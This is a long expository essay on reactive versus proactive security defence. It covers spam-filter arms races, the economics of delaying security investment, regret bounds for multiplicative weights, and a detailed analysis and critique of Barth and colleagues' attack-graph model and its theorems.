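# Reactive and proactive defence compared: what online-learning theory shows, and how far it holds for machine learning security

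## Two ways to defend a system, and the idea of regret

An organisation can defend a system against an intelligent opponent reactively or proactively. A reactive defender changes the defence only in response to attacks she has seen. A proactive defender designs it against attacks she expects but has not yet seen. For example, a bank defends reactively when it adds a check to its payment system after a fraud, and proactively when it pays testers to find the same hole before a thief does. Most organisations do some of both. The dispute is over the proportion, because staff and money are limited, and time spent preparing for attacks that never come is not available for dealing with those that do.

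Security professionals have mostly recommended the proactive approach, and researchers who study attacks on machine learning adopted that recommendation. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) challenged it with a theorem in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (called "the 2010 paper" here, after the year of its conference version). They used tools from online learning, the study of how a learner makes a series of decisions, seeing the result of each before making the next.

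### The arms race over spam

A learned spam filter is a classifier, a program that sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail after training on examples of both. Suppose the word "cheap" appears mostly in spam, so training gives it a high spam score. A spammer who notices this writes "che4p" instead. People can still read it, but the filter has no score for it. The designer retrains the filter on the new messages, and it learns "che4p" as a spam word. Then the spammer changes the spelling again. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) gives this example and describes the exchange as an endless race.

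*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes how spammers began in 2005 to put their text inside attached images, where text filters could not read it. Designers responded with fingerprints of known spam images and software that extracts text from images. Spammers defeated both by adding random noise to the images, and designers moved on to classifiers trained on visual features. Image spam later declined, though Biggio and colleagues call the cause debatable. The countermeasures may have helped, but images also took longer to generate and used more bandwidth than plain text, so spammers could send fewer of them. An attack can die out because it takes attackers too many resources, even if no defence blocks it completely.

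The race is particularly awkward for machine learning because the usual methods assume that a classifier will be used on data similar to its training data, and spammers deliberately break that assumption.

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal in 2014) presents reactive and proactive defence as two cycles. In the reactive cycle, the attacker studies the deployed classifier and devises a way around it. The designer then studies the new attack and either retrains the classifier on the new samples or adds features that detect the attack. In the proactive cycle, the designer plays both parts before deployment. The designer models what the adversary wants, knows and can alter, simulates the attacks that follow from that model, measures the damage, adds countermeasures where the damage warrants them, and repeats the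 process with the improved design.

Biggio and Roli prefer the proactive cycle because a classifier that already withstands the obvious tricks forces the attacker to spend more time, skill and resources on finding a weakness, which slows each step of the reactive race. The system should stay useful for longer and need less human attention. They add that a defender who only reacts has no protection against a kind of attack never seen before. This follows from the definition of reactive defence, since an attack must hit someone before anyone can react to it.

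None of these writers claims that simulating attacks ends the arms race. Biggio and colleagues concede that simulation leaves out whatever is unknown or changing about the adversary, and they allow in a footnote that reactive learning can compete with proactive security in certain abstract models. They also argue that designers should simulate many possible attacks because nobody can reliably predict how attackers will change the data. There is a tension in this argument, since a sceptic could conclude from the same premise that much of the effort will go into simulating attacks nobody mounts.

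### Advice to enterprises, and an economic case for waiting

The preference for proactive defence is older than machine learning security. A large organisation usually has a chief information security officer, who must choose which weaknesses to fix because the budget never covers them all. According to Barth and colleagues, the conventional wisdom was that these officers should take a "forward-looking" approach and search the enterprise for vulnerabilities that attackers might exploit later. They cite a 2005 article on security programmes and a 2009 one on security officers' priorities. They say advocates of this approach tended to equate reactive defence with short-sighted chasing of one bug after another.

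In 2003, Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn of the University of Maryland published an economic argument for delaying spending on security. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) repeats the argument with its numbers. It treats security spending as a real option, meaning an opportunity to invest that the firm may take up, put off or drop.

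In their invented example, a firm can hire security consultants for a nonrefundable fee of $1,000,000, which covers all or any part of one fiscal year. The consultants would prevent either $40,000 or $200,000 a month in losses from breaches, with equal odds, and the firm will learn which after one month. If it hires them at once, it can expect to save $120,000 a month for twelve months, or $1,440,000, which leaves $440,000 after the fee. If it waits a month and learns that the savings would be $200,000 a month, it hires them for the remaining eleven months and gains $2,200,000 less the fee, or $1,200,000. If it learns that the savings would be $40,000 a month, the remaining eleven months would save only $440,000, so it doesn't hire them and gains nothing. The expected gain from waiting is therefore $600,000, which is $160,000 more than from hiring at once.

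Waiting can save the firm from a bad purchase, but it also means one month of breaches that the consultants would have stopped. Uncertainty and irreversibility both make waiting more valuable. If the firm could recover the whole fee at any time, it would have no reason to delay.

Better forecasts can justify spending sooner. Gordon and colleagues suppose that the firm joins a group whose members share details of their breaches, which lets it guess the right monthly figure 85% of the time. It now hires at once on a favourable signal and waits out the month on an unfavourable one, and its expected gain rises to $646,000. The break-even accuracy is about 72%, below which the firm does better to ignore the signal and wait. The economic case therefore depends on how well a firm can foresee its losses. Gordon (2007) explained why this is difficult in *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the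 Private Sector*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. The benefit of security spending is a loss that does not occur, so nobody can observe it. He suggested waiting as a way to overcome part of the difficulty.

The example assumes that breaches occur at a fixed rate, whatever the firm does, and that one month is enough to reveal it. Attackers such as spammers can watch the defence and adapt, so last month's losses may be a poor guide to next month's. An argument for learning from experience therefore has to hold even against an attacker who can see what the defender has learned.

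### Regret

Online learning theory deals with such opponents. Its basic setting is a repeated game of T rounds. In each round, a learner divides one unit of some resource, such as working time, among N options.

1. The learner divides the unit among the options.
2. The opponent, who may know the division, sets a loss between 0 and 1 for each option.
3. The learner suffers the average of these losses, weighted by the shares she chose, and sees what every option would have lost.

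Freund and Schapire (1996), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, studied this as a problem of dividing resources in the worst case, so their formulation suits a security budget.

No learner can promise a small total loss, because the opponent may set every loss to 1. Regret measures something more modest. It is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single option, the one that would have done best if the learner had put everything on it in every round:

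regret = (learner's total loss) − (smallest total loss of any one option)

Nobody can identify that option until the game is over. Dividing regret by the number of rounds, T, gives the average regret per round. If this average shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, whatever the opponent does, then in the long run the learner does about as well per round as someone who knew the best unchanging choice from the start.

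A rule called multiplicative weights achieves this. Every option starts with a weight of 1, and the learner divides her unit in proportion to the weights. After each round, she multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on how the option did, so that better options get a larger share of the unit. *Private Learning Implies Online Learning* (below) and most textbooks multiply the weight of an option that lost ℓ by e^(−ηℓ), where η is a small positive number called the step size. Only proportions matter, so when losses are 0 or 1, the learner can get the same division by multiplying the weights of options with loss 0 by e^η and leaving the other weights unchanged. The idea goes back to Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, and *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) surveys the many fields that use it.

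### Three rounds with two options

Suppose a spam team divides its time between misspelled words and image spam. In each round, spammers use one of the two tricks, and the team's loss is the share of its time spent on the other. After each round, the team doubles the weight of the option that would have helped. The spammers use misspellings twice and then switch to images.

| Round | Weights (words : images) | Time on words | Time on images | Attack | Loss |
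|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 : 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | words | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2 : 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | words | 1/3 |
| 3 | 4 : 1 | 4/5 | 1/5 | images | 4/5 |

The team's total loss is 49/30, or about 1.63. If it had spent all its time on words in every round, it would have had a loss only in the third round, for a total of 1. Its regret is therefore about 0.63, or 0.21 a round. Its loss was largest in the third round because the spammers attacked where the team had just cut back.

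A team that always put all its time on the latest attack would have done slightly better here, with a loss of 1.5 if it too began with an even split. But against spammers who alternate, it is in the wrong place every round after the first and loses 1 each time, while either fixed choice loses only every other round. Its average regret stays near one half however long the game lasts. Under the doubling rule, the team facing alternating attacks swings between an even split and a two-thirds share for words, and loses 1/2 + 2/3 in each pair of rounds where a fixed choice loses 1. That is a regret of 1/12 a round, which is much smaller but does not shrink as the game goes on. Multiplying by 1.1 instead of 2 reduces it to about 1/84, so the learner should make smaller adjustments in a long game.

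### Why the average regret shrinks

Gentle reactions also have a drawback, since a cautious learner takes longer to find an option that really is better. The proof of the general bound balances the two drawbacks by tracking the sum of all the weights.

The sum starts at N. At the end it is at least as large as the weight of the best option, which is e^(−ηL*) if that option's total loss is L*. The sum also falls whenever the learner loses. In a round where she loses ℓ, the update multiplies it by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/2), a consequence of the inequality e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0. After T rounds with a total loss of L, the sum is then at most N·e^(−ηL + η²T/2). The lower limit cannot exceed the upper one, and taking logarithms gives

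L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/2.

The left side is the regret. On the right, (ln N)/η is the price of learning slowly, and ηT/2 is the price of overreacting, which grows with every round. The sum is smallest at η = √(2 ln N / T), where it equals √(2T ln N). Dividing by T, the average regret is at most

√(2 ln N / T).

*Private Learning Implies Online Learning* (2019) gives the same upper bound on the total. The argument does not assume that the losses follow a pattern or come from a probability distribution, so the bound holds against an opponent who sees the learner's division before choosing the losses.

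The bound on average regret grows slowly with the number of options because it depends on their logarithm. With 1,000 options, about 1,400 rounds bring the bound down to 0.1, and a million options need only twice as many. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds. *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (Freund and Schapire, 1999) gives a tighter bound, √(ln N / 2T) + (ln N)/T, which the 2010 paper uses. For 1,000 options and 1,400 rounds, this bound is about 0.055.

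No rule can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. If an opponent sets each loss by tossing a fair coin, every learner loses T/2 on average, while the best of many options loses less than that by an amount of order √(T ln N). The best step size depends on T, which a defender rarely knows in advance. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) gives the standard remedy, a step size of √(ln N / t) in round t, which keeps the regret at the same order for a game of any length.

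The 2010 paper applies these ideas to a game in which the options are places to spend a security budget and the fixed choice is a plan made in advance. It examines whether a learner that knows only past attacks can do as well as a defender who plans ahead.

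## The 2010 model: a budget, an attack graph and a learning rule

Barth and colleagues modelled a security officer who divides a budget, not an engineer who fixes individual bugs. They represented the system as an attack graph, which shows the states the system can be in and the steps between them. In each of many rounds, the officer spreads her budget over the steps, and the attacker then picks a route through them. The officer can move her budget after each round.

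### The attack graph and the cost of an attack

The states are the graph's vertices and the steps are its edges. In a company network, a vertex may stand for an attacker's control of a particular machine. An edge from one machine to another means that an attacker who controls the first can try to break into the second. In a complex program, the vertices may be components, and an edge joins one component to another if input sent to the first can reach the second.

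Every attack starts at a fixed vertex, s, and follows a path of edges. For example, an attacker on the internet might break into a company's web server and use its connection to the database behind it to steal credit card numbers. Each vertex has a reward, a number of zero or more that measures what reaching that state is worth to the attacker. The start vertex has a reward of zero, so nobody earns anything without attacking. The payoff of an attack a is the sum of the rewards along its path:

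payoff(a) = Σ reward(v), over the vertices v on a.

The defender has a fixed budget B. A defence allocation d gives each edge e a non-negative amount d(e), and the amounts total at most B. The defender can divide the budget as finely as she likes, for instance by giving a quarter of one employee's time to a single kind of web vulnerability.

Each edge also has an attack surface w(e), which says how much budget it takes to raise the attacker's cost there by one unit. An attacker who follows path a pays

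cost(a, d) = Σ d(e)/w(e), over the edges e on a.

Barth and colleagues compare this to defending a hallway with bricks. The wider the hallway, the more bricks a wall of a given height takes. Spending six units of budget on an edge imposes a cost of 3 on the attacker if the edge has surface 2, but only 2 if it has surface 3. A machine that runs both a web server and a mail server has a larger surface than one that runs only a web server. Spending raises the wall but does not narrow the hallway, so the surface w(e) stays the same throughout.

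In this game every attack succeeds. The attacker pays the cost of the path and collects its payoff, and the defence only determines that cost.

### Profit and return on attack

Barth and colleagues measure the attacker's incentive in two ways:

profit = payoff − cost

return on attack (ROA) = payoff / cost

An attack with a payoff of 10 and a cost of 2 has a profit of 8 and an ROA of 5. Calculating profit requires payoff and cost to be in the same units, but calculating ROA does not. An attack with a positive payoff and no cost has an infinite ROA. For a series of attacks, the ROA is the total payoff divided by the total cost, so one free attack does not make the ROA of the whole series infinite.

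The defender tries to reduce these numbers until attackers find something better to do, such as attacking another organisation or starting a legitimate business. Barth and colleagues call this cutting off "the attacker's oxygen". In 2005, Cremonini and Martini's *Evaluating Information Security Investments from Attackers Perspective* proposed measuring return on attack alongside the usual return on investment, because a security purchase can look good to the buyer and still leave attacks worthwhile.

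In one of the paper's invented cases, a firm loses $1,000 a year to unskilled intruders. It can harden its operating systems for $300, which prevents 75% of the loss, or install an intrusion detector for $100, which prevents 33%. The detector gives the better return on investment, with a net saving of about $2.30 per dollar spent, compared with $1.50 for hardening. But hardening is the better deterrent, because it leaves intruders only a quarter of their former return, while the detector leaves them two-thirds.

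Neither profit nor ROA measures the defender's loss. Cremonini and Martini warn that equating the victim's loss with the attacker's gain is often a gross simplification. For example, a vandal who wipes a database may ruin its owner while gaining almost nothing.

The attacker's costs are also hard to estimate. The University of Innsbruck's *Measuring Return on Attack* describes a project that estimates them from the public prices of exploits, which are working methods of breaking into particular software, and uses the estimates in return-on-attack (ROA) models. According to the project's description, irrational attackers complicate this approach. Barth and colleagues avoid this difficulty by allowing the attacker to choose any path for any reason, including paths that earn him very little.

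### Who moves first, and who knows what

Each round t has four steps.

1. The defender chooses an allocation, d_t.
2. The attacker chooses a path, a_t.
3. The defender learns which path he used and the attack surface of each edge on it.
4. The attacker pays cost(a_t, d_t) and collects payoff(a_t).

The attacker moves after the defender and can see exactly how she has allocated her budget. Barth and colleagues justify this by the principle that a defence should not depend on secrecy, since an allocation of staff and money is not a secret in the way a cryptographic key is.

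The reactive defender knows much less. She starts without knowing the attack graph and discovers an edge only after an attack has used it, for instance by studying the logs of an intrusion. She never learns the rewards. Formally, her allocation in each round may depend only on past attacks and the edges they used, and she must allocate nothing to any other edge. This is stricter than real life, where even a mostly reactive organisation knows about some of its weak points before anyone exploits them.

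Barth and colleagues compare the reactive defender with a proactive defender who knows the whole graph and all the rewards, but must choose one allocation at the start and keep it. The comparison covers every fixed allocation, including the minimax defence, which minimises the attacker's highest possible ROA.

The defender has the same budget B in every round and can move any part of it from one edge to another without loss. The budget therefore resembles a team of employees more than a sum of money, and the paper's example is a manager who moves people from firewall rules to database access controls. When the defender moves budget off an edge, the attacker's cost there falls immediately.

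A path cannot describe an attack that needs two things together, such as a stolen password and a connection to the internal network. For these cases, Barth and colleagues replace edges with Horn clauses, which are rules of the form "if p₁ and p₂ hold, then q follows". An attack is then a list of rules in which earlier rules supply the conditions of later ones, and its cost is again the sum of each rule's budget divided by its surface. They also treat several uncoordinated attackers as one attacker, who uses each edge in proportion to the number of attacks that use it.

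### Why cost rises in a straight line

An engineer may object that the formula for cost doesn't fit patching. If a program has one known bug and the patch costs 10 units, spending 5 achieves nothing and spending 10 closes the hole. The attacker's cost would then stay flat until the defender has paid for the patch and be very high afterwards. In the formula, every unit of budget raises the attacker's cost by the same amount, 1/w(e), and no amount of money closes an edge completely.

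Barth and colleagues accept that a step describes a single patch better, but they chose a straight line because one edge in their graph stands for many vulnerabilities. Suppose a web application has a hundred flaws, and each one that the defender removes makes the next a little harder to find. The combined effect of these small steps is close to a straight line. Barth and colleagues assume that the line is straight only locally, over modest changes in spending. To explain why more spending never blocks an attack entirely, they cite earlier work that found a roughly constant rate of vulnerability discovery in a given piece of software.

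This defence of the formula is weaker for edges that hold only a few flaws. Changing a default password on one device costs a fixed amount and ends the problem. The password also stays changed after the employee moves on to other work, whereas in the model an edge loses its protection when the budget moves elsewhere. The linear formula better suits continuing effort, such as monitoring traffic or reviewing the code of an application that changes every week.

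*Towards High-Resolution Multi-Stage Security Games* (2019) makes the broader criticism that many models in this literature treat security investment as an abstract resource spread over targets. Barth and colleagues chose that level of abstraction deliberately, but it limits how precise their results can be.

Other attack-graph models let spending lower the chance that an attack succeeds. In *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (2020), each edge has a starting probability of success, which investment reduces. Modellers can estimate the starting probability from published severity scores for known vulnerabilities. *BASCPS* (2020) describes probability functions of this kind as common in security economics and gives each edge a sensitivity, which determines how quickly spending lowers the probability there. A high sensitivity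 has much the same effect as a small attack surface. The defender in *BASCPS* makes a single move, spending her whole budget before the attacker acts, so she has no opportunity to learn.

*Morshed* (2020) sets an attacker's probability of success on an edge at e^(−x) after the defender invests x in it. The first unit cuts the probability from 1 to 0.37 and the second to 0.14, so each unit removes less than the one before. But an attacker must succeed on every edge of a path, and the product of the probabilities is e^(−(x₁ + x₂ + …)). The probability of completing the path therefore depends only on the total investment along it, as the attacker's cost does in the 2010 model when all surfaces are equal.

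### A perimeter

Suppose that only one vertex, t, has any reward. This is roughly true of a hospital if its medical records are worth far more than anything else it has. A rational attacker takes the cheapest path from s to t, so the defender wants the cheapest path to cost as much as possible.

Fulkerson and Harding (1977), in *Maximizing the minimum source-sink path subject to a budget constraint*, had solved this problem as one of lengthening the shortest route through a network within a budget. The answer uses a cut, a set of edges that every path from s to t must cross. The defender finds the cut C with the smallest total surface, which she can call Z, and spends

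d(e) = B·w(e)/Z on each edge of C, and nothing elsewhere.

Crossing any edge of the cut now costs the attacker B/Z. This is a perimeter defence, like a firewall between an organisation and the internet, where the boundary is much smaller than everything inside it.

For example, suppose the hospital has two entrances, a patient website with surface 1 and a remote-access service with surface 2. From either entrance, the attacker can reach the records through either of two internal servers, with surfaces 4 and 5. The total surface is 3 for the entrances and 9 for the internal servers. If the defender has a budget of 9 and puts 3 on the website and 6 on remote access, every attack costs 3. If she instead puts 4 and 5 on the internal servers, every attack costs 1. If she splits the budget evenly between the two layers, every attack costs 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.

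No allocation can make the cheapest path cost more than 3. Suppose an attacker picks his route at random, using the website with probability 1/3 and remote access with probability 2/3, and then the two servers with probabilities 4/9 and 5/9. A unit of budget raises his average cost by 1/3 on the website, by (2/3)/2 = 1/3 on remote access, and by only 1/9 on either server. Nine units can therefore bring his average cost to at most 3, and the cheapest path never costs more than the average. The max-flow min-cut theorem, a standard result about networks, guarantees that a suitable random choice exists for every graph.

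The case for defending the perimeter does not depend on cost being linear. In an example in *Morshed*, where spending lowers the probability that an attack succeeds, a defender's best plan is to spend her whole budget on the minimum cut. But people who misjudge probabilities overestimate how much the first unit of spending achieves on an undefended edge, so they also spend on edges outside the cut.

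### Defence in depth

Many security experts recommend several layers of protection, known as defence in depth, rather than a perimeter alone. Barth and colleagues reach the same recommendation using a graph with two edges in a row. The first leads from the internet to a web server, with surface 1 and reward 1. The second leads from the web server to a database, with surface 1/9 and reward 9. The database is much easier to defend because it accepts only simple queries, while the web server runs a whole web application. Each unit of budget adds 1 to the attacker's cost on the first edge and 9 on the second.

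The 2010 paper does not state the budget, but a budget of 2 reproduces its figures. The attacker can stop at the web server for a payoff of 1, or go on to the database for a total payoff of 10.

| Budget on web server edge | Budget on database edge | ROA if he stops at the web server | ROA if he goes on to the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | infinite | 0.56 |

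The even split is the minimax defence and limits the attacker to an ROA of 1 on either path. Moving a tenth of a unit to the database raises his ROA to 1.11 at the web server, and moving a tenth of a unit the other way raises it to 1.09 for the whole path. If the web server had no reward, the defender would put the whole budget on the database edge, which is the minimum cut. In this model, defending both layers is worthwhile because each one holds a reward.

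Practitioners usually recommend layered defences because any one layer may fail. Cremonini and Martini give the example of a firewall that stops 90% of attacks until managers, under pressure to offer new services, loosen its rules and halve its effectiveness. The attacker's return then rises from 10% to 55% of what it would be with no protection. If the firm has also hardened the machines behind the firewall, the return rises only from 2.5% to about 14%. The 2010 model has no such sudden failures, because the defender always knows what her budget achieves on the edges she has seen.

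The 2010 model also has the attacker choose his whole path in advance. *Security Games with Layered Defenses* (Ling, Černý and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who change routes midway. Each attempt on a control, such as a password check, may fail, and the defender divides a fixed amount of delay among the controls. Suppose an attempt on one route succeeds with probability 0.8 the first time and 0.6 after a failure, while an attempt on a second route succeeds with probability 0.7. The attacker does best to try the first route and switch if he fails. Ling and colleagues prove that a defence optimised against a short-sighted attacker, who always makes the attempt with the best immediate prospects, can do arbitrarily badly against one who plans ahead.

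### Algorithm 1, line by line

The reactive defender uses a version of multiplicative weights in which the options are the edges. The paper calls it Algorithm 1.

1. The defender starts with an empty list of known edges. She has nowhere to put her budget in round 1, so she spends nothing.
2. Before each later round t, she adds to the list every edge on the latest attack path.
3. She updates a score S(e) for each known edge. If the latest attack used the edge, she subtracts 1/w(e), and otherwise she leaves the score alone. A new edge starts from zero, so its first score is −1/w(e).
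4. She gives each known edge the weight β^S(e), where β is a number between 0 and 1. A negative power of such a number is greater than 1, so the weight grows with every attack on the edge.
5. She divides each weight by the sum of all the weights and spends that share of B on the edge.

Barth and colleagues set β afresh in every round. It is easier to follow the multiplier F = 1/β, which for round t is

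F = 1 + √(2 ln n / t),

where n is the number of edges known before the round. An edge that k attacks have used has the weight F^(k/w(e)).

The defender does not need the rewards for these steps, because her allocation affects an attack's cost but not its payoff.

An edge's surface affects its share of the budget. If attackers have used two edges once each, one with surface 1 and the other with surface 2, then in round 3 the multiplier is 1.68 and the weights are 1.68 and √1.68 ≈ 1.30. The edge with surface 1 gets 56% of the budget, because money raises the attacker's cost faster there. The proofs require every surface to be at least 1. The defender can ensure this by changing units, for instance by multiplying every surface and the budget by 9 in the database example, which leaves all costs unchanged.

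### Three attacks on two edges

In a simple example, two parallel edges, e1 and e2, lead from the start to a single target. Both have surface 1, and the budget is 1. The attacker uses e1, then e2, then e1 again.

| Round | Known edges | Multiplier F | Budget on e1 | Budget on e2 | Attack | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | – | 0 | 0 | e1 | 0 |
| 2 | e1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | e2 | 0 |
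| 3 | e1, e2 | 1.680 | 1/2 | 1/2 | e1 | 1/2 |
| 4 | e1, e2 | 1.589 | 0.614 | 0.386 | | |

The first attack costs the attacker nothing because the defender knows of no edge to defend. The defender then knows only e1, so she puts her whole budget there, and the formula gives F = 1 because ln 1 = 0. The second attack also costs nothing, since the attacker uses an edge the defender has never seen.

After two attacks each edge has been used once, so the weights are equal whatever the multiplier (1 + √(2 ln 2 / 3) = 1.680 in round 3), and she splits the budget evenly. The third attack costs 1/2. Now e1 has been used twice and e2 once, and the multiplier is 1 + √(2 ln 2 / 4) = 1.589. The weights are 1.589² = 2.524 and 1.589, so e1 gets 2.524/4.113, about 61% of the budget.

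Over the three rounds the attacker has paid 1/2 in total. He would have paid 2 against a proactive defender who had put the whole budget on e1, and 3/2 against one who had split it evenly. Most of this gap comes from the two free attacks. An edge is undiscovered only the first time it is attacked, so such losses stop when no undiscovered edges remain.

### Reacting too fast or too slowly

If the multiplier is very large, the defender puts nearly the whole budget on one edge. Barth and colleagues describe this as moving the whole budget to the edge with the smallest surface on the most recently attacked path. But their formula favours the edge attacked most often relative to its surface, which need not be on that path. An attacker can exploit this by alternating between targets, as spammers can against a team that always chases the latest trick. With two equal edges, every second attack costs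 him nothing, so his average cost is 1/4 a round, compared with 1/2 against a fixed even split.

If the multiplier is close to 1, the defender barely reacts. Suppose an attacker uses e1 in nine of his first ten attacks and e2 in the other. With a constant multiplier of 1.01, the defender then has only 52% of her budget on e1. Algorithm 1 uses a multiplier of about 1.36 at that point and puts 92% there.

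The multiplier in Algorithm 1 shrinks over time, like the step size for games of unknown length. With two known edges, it falls to about 1.12 by round 100 and 1.04 by round 1,000. It is larger when there are more edges, because the defender starts with its budget spread thinly and evenly and has more of it to reallocate. With 1,000 known edges, the multiplier is still 1.37 at round 100.

The rule also gives all past attacks equal weight, so their order does not affect the scores. If an attacker uses e1 twenty times and then discovers e2, the first attack on e2 gives it only 1.4% of the budget, and e2 needs nineteen more attacks to receive half. Barth and colleagues end their paper by advising security officers to consider all previous attacks but to discount past ones exponentially, which Algorithm 1 does not do.

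### How the rule finds a perimeter or layers

In the database example, Algorithm 1 pushes the budget towards the even split even though the defender never sees the rewards. When the web server edge holds less than half the budget, an attacker who seeks the highest ROA stops at the web server, and his attack strengthens that edge. When it holds more than half, he goes on to the database, which strengthens the database edge much more than the web server edge, because their surfaces are 1 and 9. Each attack on the web server edge adds 1/9 to the size of its score, and each attack on the database edge adds 1. The scores therefore stay level, and the budget close to an even split, if he stops at the web server eight times for every time he goes on to the database.

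The rule finds a perimeter in a similar way. An undiscovered edge costs nothing to cross, so an attacker looking for the cheapest route tends to use edges the defender does not know about, and she discovers them when he does. From then on he takes whichever path is cheapest, and the rule raises the cost of that path.

A defender who already knows the attack graph can compute a good allocation before anyone attacks. *Design is as Easy as Optimization*, by Chakrabarty, Mehta and Vazirani, gives an algorithm that starts by spreading the budget evenly over all the edges. It computes the cheapest path, multiplies the weights of that path's edges by a constant factor, and repeats with the new weights. For a budget of 1 and n edges, the average of all the allocations comes within ε of the best possible one after a number of repetitions proportional to ln n / ε². The procedure is proactive because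 the algorithm generates the attacks itself and the defender must know every edge beforehand. Algorithm 1 applies the same kind of update to the paths that real attackers take.

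## What the theorems prove, step by step

Two theorems by Barth and colleagues compare Algorithm 1 with the best fixed defence for every possible sequence of attacks. Theorem 1 concerns the attacker's profit and Theorem 3 his return on attack (ROA). The main conclusion holds up under a close check, but the proof contains a false step and the constant in Theorem 1 is too small.

### The profit theorem

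Let n be the number of edges in the attack graph, and let u be the average of 1/w(e) over all of them, which is 1 if every edge has surface 1. According to Theorem 1, after T rounds and for every fixed allocation d*,

(average profit against Algorithm 1) − (average profit against d*) ≤ B·√(ln n / 2T) + B·(ln n + u)/T.

The right side shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, and the rewards do not appear in it.

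Suppose the graph consists of ten edges of surface 1, all leaving the start. The bound is about 0.14B a round after 100 rounds and about 0.037B after 1,000. A planner who spreads her budget evenly makes every attack cost 0.1B. No allocation can guarantee more, so 0.1B is the value of the game. If the attacks are spread evenly over the ten edges, the bound is therefore uninformative at 100 rounds, because it would hold even if every attack cost nothing. At 1,000 rounds it ensures that attacks cost at least 0.063B on average. The guarantee is much stronger against an attacker who always uses the same edge. The best fixed defence would make each of his attacks cost B, and a gap of 0.037B is less than 4% of that.

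### When the defender knows every edge

Barth and colleagues begin with an easier case, in which the defender knows the whole graph and starts with an even split. Her rule, Algorithm 2, uses the same update as Algorithm 1 but with a constant multiplier, 1 + √(2 ln n / T), chosen for a game of known length. The proof has four steps.

1. The payoff of an attack is the same whatever the defence, so for a given sequence of attacks it cancels. The difference in profit is the difference in the attacker's costs.
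2. Each unit of budget on edge e adds 1/w(e) to the cost of every attack that uses e. The best fixed defence therefore puts the whole budget on one edge, the one with the most attacks relative to its surface. The edges play the part of the options in an online learning problem.
3. The standard bounds apply to losses between 0 and 1. The proof gives an edge a loss of 1 − 1/w(e) when an attack uses it and 1 otherwise. The learner actually works with −1/w(e) and 0, but adding 1 to every number multiplies all the weights by the same factor and leaves the shares unchanged.
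4. A bound of Freund and Schapire's on average regret, multiplied by B, then limits the gap in cost.

The third step requires every surface to be at least 1, since 1 − 1/w(e) is otherwise negative. Barth and colleagues state the theorem for any system, but it is false without this condition. If two edges have surface 1/100, every cost is a hundred times what it would be with surface 1, and so is the gap that an unfavourable sequence of attacks can produce. The leading term of the bound does not depend on surface, so it stays the same. Changing units, as in the database example, removes the problem but weakens the guarantee, because multiplying the budget by 9 also multiplies the leading term by 9.

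### When edges are hidden

Algorithm 1 has to discover the edges. In each round, it chooses the allocation Algorithm 2 would choose on the edges discovered so far, using the multiplier suited to a game ending in that round. Barth and colleagues argue in Lemma 8 that hiding the edges adds at most B·u to the defender's total loss over the whole game, compared with running Algorithm 2 on the full graph.

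They claim that Algorithm 1 spends at least as much as Algorithm 2 on an edge that attackers have used before, because it divides the budget among fewer edges. On an edge under attack for the first time, Algorithm 1 spends nothing. Algorithm 2 spends at most B/n there, since every edge starts with that share and the share shrinks each time attackers strike another edge. A first attack happens at most once per edge, so the total loss is at most the sum of B/(n·w(e)) over all edges, which is B·u.

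With ten edges of surface 1, this comes to B in total, even if ten attacks cost the attackers nothing. Not knowing the edges makes little difference because a learner who knew them, but not the attackers' habits, would have spread her budget too thinly to make those ten attacks cost much.

The claim about old edges is false because the two algorithms use different multipliers. Suppose there are two edges, e1 and e2, each with surface 1, and attackers have used e1 ten times and e2 once. In round 12, Algorithm 1 has a multiplier of 1.34 and puts about 7% of the budget on e2. Algorithm 2, tuned for a game of 1,000 rounds, has a multiplier of 1.037 and puts about 42% there. An attack on e2 therefore costs about six times as much against Algorithm 2 as against Algorithm 1.

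The argument becomes sound if both learners use the same multiplier in each round. The learner who knows all the edges then has the same weights on the old edges, plus a weight of 1 for every undiscovered one, so her share on each old edge is smaller. The loss from hidden edges is still at most B·u. But her multiplier now changes from round to round, and the bound for a constant multiplier doesn't cover her.

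### The constant and the changing multiplier

The bound for a constant multiplier also has a problem. Barth and colleagues (2010) use √(ln n / 2T) + (ln n)/T, citing Freund and Schapire's 1999 paper. For the same multiplier, Freund and Schapire's 1996 paper, *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, gives √(2 ln n / T) + (ln n)/T, whose leading term is twice as large. The smaller constant is correct for a learner with about twice the step size. The textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* proves it for a step size of √(8 ln n / T), whereas the multiplier Barth and colleagues use corresponds to about √(2 ln n / T).

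In a sequence of 1,000 attacks on two edges of surface 1, the first 880 alternate between e1 and e2, and the last 120 all use e1. The best fixed defence puts the whole budget on e1 and costs the attackers 560B in total. Algorithm 1 costs them about 533B, so the gap is about 27B, more than the 20.3B that Theorem 1 allows. The defender loses about 9B during the alternating attacks, because her small adjustments keep favouring the edge that attackers have just used, and another 18B while she moves her budget to e1 at the end.

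No adjustment of the multiplier can make the published constant correct. In *Optimal anytime regret with two experts*, Harvey, Liaw and colleagues (2020) prove that when learners do not know how long the game will last, as Algorithm 1 does not, the best guarantee on total regret that holds at every time t with two options is about 0.653√t. For two edges of surface 1, the leading term of Theorem 1 is 0.589√T in units of B, which is below that limit.

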